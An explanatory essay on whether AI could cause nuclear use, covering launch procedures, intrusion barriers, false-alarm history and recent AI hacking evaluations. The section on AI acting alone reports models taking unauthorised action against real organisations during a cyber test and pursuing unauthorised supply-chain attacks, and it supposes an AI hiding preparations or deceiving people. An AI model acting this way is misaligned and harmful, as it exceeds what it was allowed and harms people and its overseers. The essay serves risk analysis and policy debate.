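# Could AI Set Off Nuclear Weapons, and Should That Danger Come Before Gradual Social Harms?

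## What the claim says and how a nuclear launch works

In the usual version of the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could set off a nuclear war, an AI breaks into military computers, takes control of the missiles and fires them. Filmmakers told versions of this story decades before anyone could have built such a system. More recently, diplomats, military planners and AI researchers have taken up the subject. Some people think a danger this large should take priority over anything else AI might do. Others reply that it draws attention away from slower damage to work, information, mental health and institutions.

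The best-known version is *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who hacks into NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war because he mistakes its computer for a game. According to MEL Magazine, President Ronald Reagan had recently seen the film when he described its plot at a White House meeting on 8 June 1983 and asked whether something like this could really happen. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think", and that Reagan signed a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications fifteen months after asking the question. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, credits the film with prompting the Defense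 Department's first study of its own cyber vulnerability. Vessey's answer concerned break-ins, so it supported the first half of the film's plot but left open whether an intruder could go on to cause a launch.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) traces the story of AI starting a nuclear war to *The Invisible Boy*, a 1957 film, and follows it through the *Terminator* series to a February 2026 New York Post headline about "bloodthirsty" AI models. The newspaper was reporting on simulated crises in which researchers at King's College London had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the decision-makers. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, blames such films for some of the alarm around the subject and says they do little to help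 people understand it.

Some also cite the Doomsday Clock to support the claim. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others founded in 1945, sets this symbolic clock each year to express how near its experts think the world is to catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 they moved it to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever. AI Frontiers correctly presents the fear of AI in nuclear decisions as a reason for the move, but leaves out most of the other reasons. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) also cites three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, climate change and engineered pathogens. It mentions AI in nuclear command and control as a subject that Washington, Moscow and Beijing should discuss. Because the clock reflects expert concern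 about many things at once, its setting does not give a probability of AI-caused war. The board's specific worry about AI is overreliance rather than a break-in. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) warns that commanders may come to depend too heavily on systems whose workings they cannot inspect, even if a person always makes the final decision.

### Four claims in one phrase

*WarGames* combines several dangers: a teenager hacks into a military computer, the military has given that computer control of its missiles, and officers almost retaliate against an attack it is only simulating. The research literature covers a similar range. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) lists miscalculation by machines, the bypassing of human checks on escalation, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. Separating these dangers helps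 because a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

Launch by intrusion is nuclear use caused by someone or something that breaks into the systems that carry or execute launch orders. For example, an AI agent working for a hostile state gets into the network that connects headquarters with missile crews. It sends an order that the crews accept as genuine, and they launch.

In launch by delegation, a state gives a machine the authority to decide to launch. A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack might let a computer retaliate on his behalf. The computer would then launch if it determined, rightly or wrongly, that the capital had been destroyed.

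In a launch by deception or error, people still make the decision, but they base it on false information. Suppose an AI combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports incoming missiles. The president has a few minutes to decide, believes the report and orders retaliation.

The remaining possibility is that AI causes a war to turn nuclear without having any role in the nuclear forces. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy relies on the same satellites for its nuclear forces, it could take their loss for a threat to its nuclear deterrent and respond accordingly.

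A rule that a human must always decide would exclude delegation, but it would not prevent deception, in which a human makes the decision and is wrong. Stronger encryption would make intrusion harder but would not help with Lin's satellites. How much weight each claim deserves depends on what has to happen between a warning and a launch order, and between that order and a missile launch.

### From warning to launch

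Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Specialists often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

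In these systems, a leader gives an order and a chain of people passes it down to the launchers. That chain is supposed to make sure that a proper order arrives and that nothing happens without one. Lin points out that no known system has a "button" that a leader can press to send a signal straight to a missile's engines.

In the United States, the process would normally begin with sensors. Infrared satellites look for the heat of missile launches worldwide, and ground radars track the missiles in flight. Officers combine the two under a rule called dual phenomenology, which calls for two independent sources based on different physical principles. A cloud or glitch that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not cause one on a radar as well. The rule offers less protection against bad data that enters after the two streams are combined, as happened in 1979 when a training tape ended up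 in a live warning computer.

If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. The Congressional Research Service describes the next steps in a separate briefing on launch authority. A military aide stays close to the president with a satchel called the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, to draw up another. The president then reads codes from a card called the "biscuit" to prove their identity, and the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

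The president does not need anyone's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command.

Strategic Command turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a coded order that travels by landline or radio to silos, submarines and bombers. Aircraft can relay it to submarines at sea. The crews check that the message is authentic, and the procedure requires more than one person to carry it out. Many American warheads have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents the warhead from arming without the right code. They also have sensors that keep them inert unless they detect the motion of a real flight or drop.

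Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, describes two aims behind this system in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Negative controls keep a weapon from going off without authority, while positive controls make sure that it works when the president wants it to. Engineers have to serve both aims, but some measures that serve one interfere with the other. For example, any extra check against forged orders could also stop a real one.

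The arrangement protects against some of the four claimed dangers better than others. A forged order has to get past authentication, several people and the weapon's locks. A genuine order based on false information gets past all of them, because the crews check whether the president gave the order but cannot check whether the president was right. Senior officers could question the order's legality, but according to the Congressional Research Service, this would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. So most of the protection against deception or error has to come before the president gives the order.

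Other states handle launches differently. AI Frontiers reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can order a launch. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, a promise the United States has always declined to make. Russia, like the United States, keeps land-based missiles ready to fire at short notice. Long writes that Soviet leaders built Perimeter, a semi-automated system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership, because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with advance authority.

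### The decision window and launch on warning

AI Frontiers puts the time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, as most writers do. These figures are missile flight times. A missile from Russian territory needs about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might need half that. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, detection, assessment, the conference, the choice, authentication and the launch must all fit within the flight time. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts estimate the president personally would have less than ten minutes.

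Missiles in silos cannot move, and an attacker knows where they are. To keep them from being destroyed on the ground, a country can launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors report an attack but before any enemy weapon has exploded. If the sensors are wrong, that country will have launched a first strike by mistake.

The president does not have to do this. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later, and bombers can take off early as a precaution. The ten-minute figure therefore applies to one scenario, a large attack on silos and command posts. A nuclear war that grew out of fighting in Europe might leave more time, and a president who chose to use nuclear weapons first would not have to decide before incoming missiles landed.

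People have long argued over whether the United States should keep the prompt option. Critics say the time pressure could start a war by mistake, and they point to several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders answer that the option strengthens deterrence, that the president can always wait, and that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This last point seems right about a small or odd-looking warning in a quiet month. It is less reassuring about a large, consistent warning during a crisis, which is what a skilled forger would try to imitate. Lin observes that a country could remove much of the risk from erroneous warnings by giving up its silo missiles, since it would then have nothing it needed to launch in a hurry, but he takes no position on whether it should.

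Hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, may shorten the window. AI Frontiers argues that they cut it to less than ten minutes. That may overstate the loss for a country with good satellites, because infrared sensors would still detect the launch. Much of the lost time would be time for radar to confirm the attack. The two-source rule relies on that confirmation, so leaders might have to choose between waiting for it and acting on one kind of evidence.

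### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Specialists also classify nuclear use by how intentional it is. Schneider gives the standard definitions. Deliberate escalation means using nuclear weapons as part of a strategy to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. During much of the Cold War, for instance, NATO expected to lose a conventional war in Europe and planned to use nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet advance.

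Inadvertent escalation grows out of a conventional war without either side planning it. Typically, one side attacks a radar, command post or missile base for ordinary military reasons, and the other side believes a nuclear strike is about to follow. The danger rises when the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces, which Schneider and others call entanglement.

Accidental use is use that no authorised person chose. It can happen when a crew misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails. Schneider traces most such risks to organisations' earlier decisions, such as putting forces on high alert or giving local commanders advance permission to fire.

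A launch on a false warning fits poorly into this scheme. It is not strictly an accident, because the president chooses it, but the president would not have chosen it knowing the facts. Schneider discusses false warnings and manipulated data under inadvertent escalation in one place and under accidental use in another. The distinction matters in practice because locks, codes and two-person rules help prevent accidental use. They do little to stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning, since they are designed to let the president's orders through.

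### Where AI enters

Nuclear forces already use computers throughout their operations, although debates about AI and nuclear weapons tend to assume that the two are still separate. Lin starts from the idea that AI is another way of programming computers, so it could be used anywhere a computer is. That includes the word processor in which a staff officer writes a report on missile maintenance, where AI could complete the officer's words.

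In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss the subject. They sorted the possible uses into eight categories. The table also shows the level of risk that the participants, or Long in his paper for them, saw in each.

| Category | What AI might do | Risk |
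|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions, ageing and safety of warheads | Lower |
| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data and intelligence, including early warning | Mixed |
| Decision-making | Support leaders' conferences and advise the president | Potentially extreme |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targeting | Lower |
| Communications | Route messages and find new paths when links fail | Lower |
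| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict faults | Lower |
| Force management | Help with logistics, training and readiness | Lower |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier links to automatic launch | Low at one end, highest at the other |

Some of this already happens. The US agency that analyses satellite images uses machine learning for much of its first sorting, because there are too many images for people to look at. Military planners choose both nuclear and conventional targets from those images. Automated systems also do much of the processing of American missile-warning data. Little else is on the public record. Participants in the federation's meeting assumed that AI is already present in parts of NC3, while Lin writes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses it for any particular command task. Both can be true, so outsiders have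 to argue mostly from what would be possible or sensible.

The experts disagree most clearly about early warning. Long expects AI to help because new signals can be compared with extensive records of past launches, and he thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated system. Marion Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, agrees that faster analysis could give leaders more time, but she worries about neural networks, which find patterns in data by methods that people cannot easily trace. An officer who receives an alarm from one may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. There is also very little data from real nuclear crises to train these networks on. Long's launch records answer only part of this objection, because they can be used to train a system to recognize a missile but contain nothing about how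 rivals behave on the edge of nuclear war.

People also disagree about whether faster decisions are desirable. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human still in the loop. One panellist at the federation's meeting thought that delay is useful, because slow diplomatic channels between people give a crisis time to cool. Faster analysis helps if it gives the president longer to think, but not if planners use it to make the whole process happen sooner.

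Proposals for decision support are harder to judge because the changes can come in small steps. American presidents already have a decision aid, the binder of nuclear options that officials call the Black Book. Long asks what would change if the same pages appeared on a tablet. The next version might link to databases, a later one might work out what the president is trying to ask, and a still later one might recommend courses of action with arguments for and against, as human advisers do now. He thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably be riskier than the one before. The president would still give the order at every stage, but it is less clear how much of the judgment behind it would remain the president's own. Long cautions that research on how people reason alongside advanced AI is at an early stage.

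## Could an AI break into launch systems?

For launch by intrusion to happen, all of these would have to be true:

1. Someone, or some AI system, wants a launch or sets one off by mistake.
2. The intruder reaches networks that are largely isolated from the outside world.
3. The intruder produces an order that passes authentication.
4. Human crews carry out the order, or the intruder gets around them.
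5. The weapon's own locks open.
6. Nobody stops the launch in time.

An intruder's chance of getting past all six obstacles cannot be higher than the chance of getting past the hardest one. The obstacles are not entirely separate, because one corrupt insider could help an intruder past several of them. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, which publishes more about its nuclear forces and their faults than other nuclear powers do.

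### Who would want a launch

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the political scientist Jon Lindsay lists 21 ways hacking could make nuclear war more likely. In one of them, an insider or a hacker with false credentials orders a launch that the country's leaders do not want. Lindsay thinks this scenario needs strong assumptions, starting with the attacker's motive. A hostile government would rarely gain from firing its enemy's missiles, because the war that followed could easily reach its own territory. A group that wanted mass destruction for its own sake would have a clearer motive.

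An intruder might also cause a launch by accident. Lindsay includes a case in which malicious code malfunctions inside a command system and automatically triggers a launch, and he points out that even the best hackers make mistakes. An intruder's lack of motive to cause a launch is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears. But to cause one, a mistake would have to produce something that the rest of the system accepted as a genuine order, which is much less likely than a crash.

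### Reaching isolated networks

Senior American officers have called the cyber threat to today's nuclear command and control "fairly minimal". In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), Lin attributes this to the system's isolation. How the parts are connected matters more than their age. Even recent components use an old layout of dedicated point-to-point lines, with few links to other military or civilian networks.

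Lin writes that organisations often wrongly believe their critical networks are isolated, and that careless staff can help an intruder reach even a network that is. In *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* (Gulf News, 2017), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who co-founded the anti-nuclear-weapons group Global Zero, describes two cases in which equipment was less protected than people had thought. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon found that outside hackers could have gained control of a naval radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Years later, investigators found that internet connections at Minuteman missile silos could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Blair learned of both weaknesses from officials, and he does not report that anyone exploited either of them.

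The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found widespread security flaws in other American weapons. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests that the Defense Department ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could have wrecked a mission. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. In one programme, staff had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

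GAO did not name the systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them carried nuclear weapons or launch orders. The developers also had a chance to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the testers mostly used simple tools and did not imitate the full range of attackers, so they probably missed many flaws. The review is strong evidence that the Pentagon had neglected security in new weapons, but weaker evidence about a command network that still relies on separate lines.

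That difference is shrinking because the United States is replacing much of the network. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, testified in 2014 that the military was moving from hardwired lines to a national system based on internet protocols. A later head of the command, General John Hyten, said nuclear command and control was intertwined with a planned network that would link the sensors and weapons of all the services. In a 2021 study, Lin explains that this worries security specialists because every new function makes software more complex, and complex software has more room for flaws. New equipment is also most vulnerable when it enters service, because nobody has had years to find its faults.

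Lin recommends that designers start with the few functions nuclear command cannot do without, and perhaps build an independent backup for only those. He also recommends running the old and new systems side by side for a long time and comparing their outputs. This would be expensive, and he expects military users to resist giving up functions for security. Isolation is therefore a good reason to doubt that an intruder could reach launch systems today, but a weaker one for the 2030s.

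### Producing an order that people obey

An intruder who got onto a network would not have a valid launch order. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* (2010), Blair writes that American strategic forces will not accept an order without the proper unlock codes, which few people can normally see. He also reports that a custodian mishandled these codes in 1993 and exposed them to unauthorised people, and he does not rule out help from a corrupt insider. An AI skilled at finding software flaws would still need to obtain any code stored outside the systems it could break into. A flaw in the equipment that checks the codes would be more serious, but the public record does not allow a confident estimate of how likely such a flaw is.

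The crews are another obstacle. American procedure requires more than one person to carry out a launch. Blair says the Navy redesigned its procedures after the discovery about the naval transmitter, so that submarine crews would accept an unexpected launch order only if they could verify it through a second source. Controlling one transmitter would therefore no longer be enough for an intruder. A crew would also have more reason to doubt a forged order during a quiet week than when everybody already expected war.

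Blair worries more that someone could bypass the crews and send a command directly to the missiles. He writes that silo missiles respond to the right command no matter who sends it. An intruder who did this would not have to persuade sceptical officers, but would still need the codes and access to the right part of the system.

The warhead has its own coded locks and motion sensors, but the locks offer little protection against an intruder who already has the right codes, and a real missile flight would satisfy the sensors. Lin raises the possibility that someone could plant a flaw in a warhead's electronics during manufacture or assembly. That would require access to a closely guarded supply chain, probably years in advance, and the flaw would have to go undetected in later inspections.

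### The Wyoming missiles and the chance to stop a launch

On 23 October 2010, a control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to an official military account, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). A spokesman said one launch control centre had transmitted in the wrong time slot, scrambling the information that others received. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reports that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Security forces checked all 50 sites and found no sign of sabotage.

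Politicians mainly asked whether the United States could still have fired the missiles. The Air Force answered that backup systems were working and that an airborne control centre could have taken over. Blair thought this was the wrong question, because the underground crews had also lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt during the outage. If someone had already found a way to send a valid command, one of the main ways to stop it would have been unavailable.

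The incident partly supports Blair, because an ordinary hardware fault removed a safeguard from 50 missiles at once. It does not show that anyone could have launched them. To do that, an intruder would have needed the codes and a route to the missiles during those 45 minutes, or would have had to cause the outage deliberately. The Pentagon dismissed the scenario as implausible, and Blair called it a remote worst case. President Obama nevertheless ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses, and they found the problem with the silos' internet connections.

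Nobody can recall a Minuteman missile after launch, and it cannot destroy itself in flight. American missiles are normally aimed at the open ocean as a precaution against accidents, but Blair does not think this would stop a determined intruder. The remaining hope would be that the other side did not retaliate. Pakistan did not retaliate when India fired a missile into its territory by mistake in 2022, but a speaker in Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke* called it very lucky that this happened during a relatively peaceful period. It is also much easier to hold fire after a single stray missile than after dozens of nuclear ones.

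### What AI changes

Until recently, finding a serious flaw in well-tested software took rare skill and a lot of time. Turning that flaw into an exploit, a working method of attack, often took more. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could do both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

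The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then checked whether the flaw was real and important. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

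The larger change was in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine such pieces into complete attacks, and that this was one of the main reasons it did not make the model generally available.

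The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks and reported a significant improvement on attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 2026). It was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a newer version soon cleared all of the institute's attack simulations.

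The pace of improvement has increased. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

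These simulations leave out much of what protects a military network. AISI notes that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* took the April results to mean that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. Its successors may be able to, but clearing every simulation would not prove it, because the simulations lack those defenses.

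### From common software to military systems

Flaws in browsers and operating systems matter to the military because many weapon systems depend on commercial and open-source software and inherit its weaknesses, according to Defense Department reports cited by GAO. As nuclear command moves towards internet protocols, more of its components may resemble the software that Mythos Preview examined. An attacker could also start from the ordinary office networks of contractors and maintenance firms and look for a way further in.

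The Anthropic tests were easier than an attack on a nuclear network in one important respect, because the model usually had the source code and could run the program any number of times, with tools that confirmed each crash. Carlini and colleagues also report success without source code, but an attacker would still need a copy of the program. Someone attacking a foreign command system might have neither a copy nor a way to practise. Lindsay writes that such an operation would take long reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of that country's equipment and procedures, and rehearsals to make sure the attack worked as intended. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian fuel plant, took years of preparation and a lot of intelligence work. Lindsay expects an operational nuclear force to be a harder target.

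AI could shorten some of that work. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* (2026), the former Pentagon cyber official Michael Sulmeyer divides an attack into reconnaissance, getting in, staying in, moving through the network and producing the final effect. He thinks AI could help with all of these, perhaps most with staying hidden and least with the final effect. In an attack on a launch system, the final effect is the launch itself, which involves codes and crews. In the same discussion, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, compares two Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Hackers working manually caused a blackout in 2015. A year later they used a highly automated attack, but made mistakes and cut the power for only about an hour. Buchanan considers the second attack a near miss and wonders what a model like Mythos would have done with the same opportunity.

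Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had similar tools. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb*, is more pessimistic, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to fix them all. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

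Nuclear command systems might be easier to defend than most. Their owner has the source code and an attacker probably does not, so the military could have AI search new software for flaws before connecting it to anything. Fixing the flaws could take longer than finding them. Officials in one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days but that full testing could take months. They had reason to be careful, because an update that breaks a missile system could be a catastrophe.

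### Why disabling is easier than launching

An intruder has to make a long series of things work correctly to launch a missile, but may be able to disable one by making a single thing fail. Many of the safeguards increase this difference, because crews do not launch if a code is wrong or a message arrives garbled. Random damage to such a system is therefore much more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one.

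The public examples involve disabling weapons rather than launching them. The weakness at the Minuteman silos could have put missiles out of action for days or weeks, but Blair does not describe it as a way to fire them. Lin gives the example of an aircraft that cannot drop its bomb because an attacker has disabled the computer that controls the release. The United States has reportedly used cyber and electronic means to try to stop North Korean missiles from working. Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* warns that if countries adopted such attacks as missile defence, other states, and possibly non-state groups, would follow.

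In ordinary software, too, breaking something is different from controlling it. When Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on roughly a thousand open-source projects, it produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of their severity scale and took complete control of a program's execution in ten cases. The old OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over. The model also found a flaw in a program that separates customers' systems in cloud computing, but could not build a working exploit from it. Better models will probably turn more crashes into control, but in a nuclear system, controlling a computer would still be only one of the steps.

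Attacks that disable or confuse a system can also lead to nuclear war. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, warns that commanders could face false warnings or lose trust in their ability to control their forces. An intruder could cause a launch by forging warning data, without gaining access to a missile.

Lindsay considers secret sabotage the most dangerous of his 21 scenarios. Suppose one country has quietly disabled part of a rival's nuclear command system. It cannot threaten the rival with this, because the rival would then find and fix the problem. So during a crisis the attacker believes it could win a nuclear war with bearable losses, while the rival believes its own forces still work, and neither has a reason to back down. Lindsay argues that even calm and rational leaders could go to war in this situation, whereas most of his other scenarios require somebody to panic or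 make a mistake. He also emphasises that the sabotage would be difficult and that all of his scenarios are very unlikely.

### States, groups and AI acting alone

States are the most capable intruders but have the least reason to fire another country's missiles. Lindsay expects attacks on nuclear command systems to come mainly from other nuclear powers, because an attacker would want its own nuclear forces in case the operation failed. He worries most about pairs such as North Korea and the United States, where a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences faces a rival with strong hackers. On a November 2025 podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, examined the related idea that AI could let one country disable another's command networks and escape retaliation. A country that could do this would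 have enormous power to coerce others.

States already use AI for hacking. Krishnan describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored groups used the company's Claude models against about thirty organisations, including government agencies. Buchanan thinks a government with a model like Mythos would use it mostly to collect intelligence and gain hidden access to foreign networks. Even this is risky in nuclear networks. Lindsay and Lin both point out that spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of break-in, so a country that finds an intruder in its command system during a crisis may assume that an attack has started. If AI makes break-ins easier, such discoveries could become more common.

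Non-state groups have more varied motives and far fewer resources than states. Lindsay wrote in 2019 that they were unlikely to have much ability to attack nuclear command systems. AI has since weakened part of that argument. Krishnan cites an Anthropic estimate that others would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. It did not know whether open models would match the closed models' latest jumps in performance as quickly.

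A capable amateur group may therefore soon have tools that only governments had a few years ago. Krishnan worries mainly about civilian infrastructure, such as water utilities and hospitals, and mentions nuclear weapons only as a comparison. To launch a missile, the group would still need secret knowledge of one country's procedures, a route into a separate network and valid codes. A model cannot supply these just by being good at programming. Recruiting an insider would help more, and terrorists could have tried that before AI. Lindsay's judgment still seems right about launching missiles, but it is less secure about lesser disruptions.

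An AI acting on its own would not need a hostile government or terrorist group behind it. Researchers have not shown a model trying to start a nuclear war through a real command system, but they have seen models attack targets that nobody told them to attack. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October it published an investigation of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software or components that other people rely on). In separate simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

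These cases answer the objection that an AI would never attack outside systems unless a person wanted it to. They do not show that a model would seek a nuclear launch, and tampering with commercial software falls far short of defeating launch controls. An AI would face the same codes and crews as any human intruder, and would probably need to hide its preparations for months. It might get further by deceiving or recruiting people than by hacking alone.

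## Could false information lead people to order a launch?

Someone who forges a warning of attack does not have to get past the codes, crews and locks that protect against a forged launch order, because a president who believes the warning may give a genuine order. A broken part or an odd reflection can also create a false warning without any attacker.

To cause a launch, the false warning still has to convince officers who see doubtful data all the time. The president then has to order the launch without waiting to see whether a warhead lands.

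### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American officers evaluated doubtful warnings every day during the Cold War. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in that period led to the next step, a threat assessment conference with senior commanders. The last step, a conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

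The most realistic false alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979. Forden describes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* how screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations. They found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert.

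According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing the computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow moved onto the live display. Most accounts instead blame a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake, which the Archive considers a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD then built a separate test site to stop simulated data from entering the live system again.

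That alarm did not happen at 3 a.m., the hour given in a famous story in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling President Carter. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a night call about a different alarm, on 3 October 1979, when a radar registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call and said it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

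At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, while NORAD said it had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

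The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos, and NORAD's staff couldn't see what their equipment was sending. The same chip had already caused a six-second false warning on 28 May, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter. It failed again on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

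The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tenser time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Moscow worried that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an attack. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then more, up to five in total. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sun, a satellite and the missile fields in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, decided the alarm was false because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual.

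Petrov probably did less to prevent a nuclear war than many people think. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet strategy still relied on retaliating with whatever survived an attack. The General Staff might have raised its forces' readiness, but it was unlikely to launch on satellite data alone. Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles.

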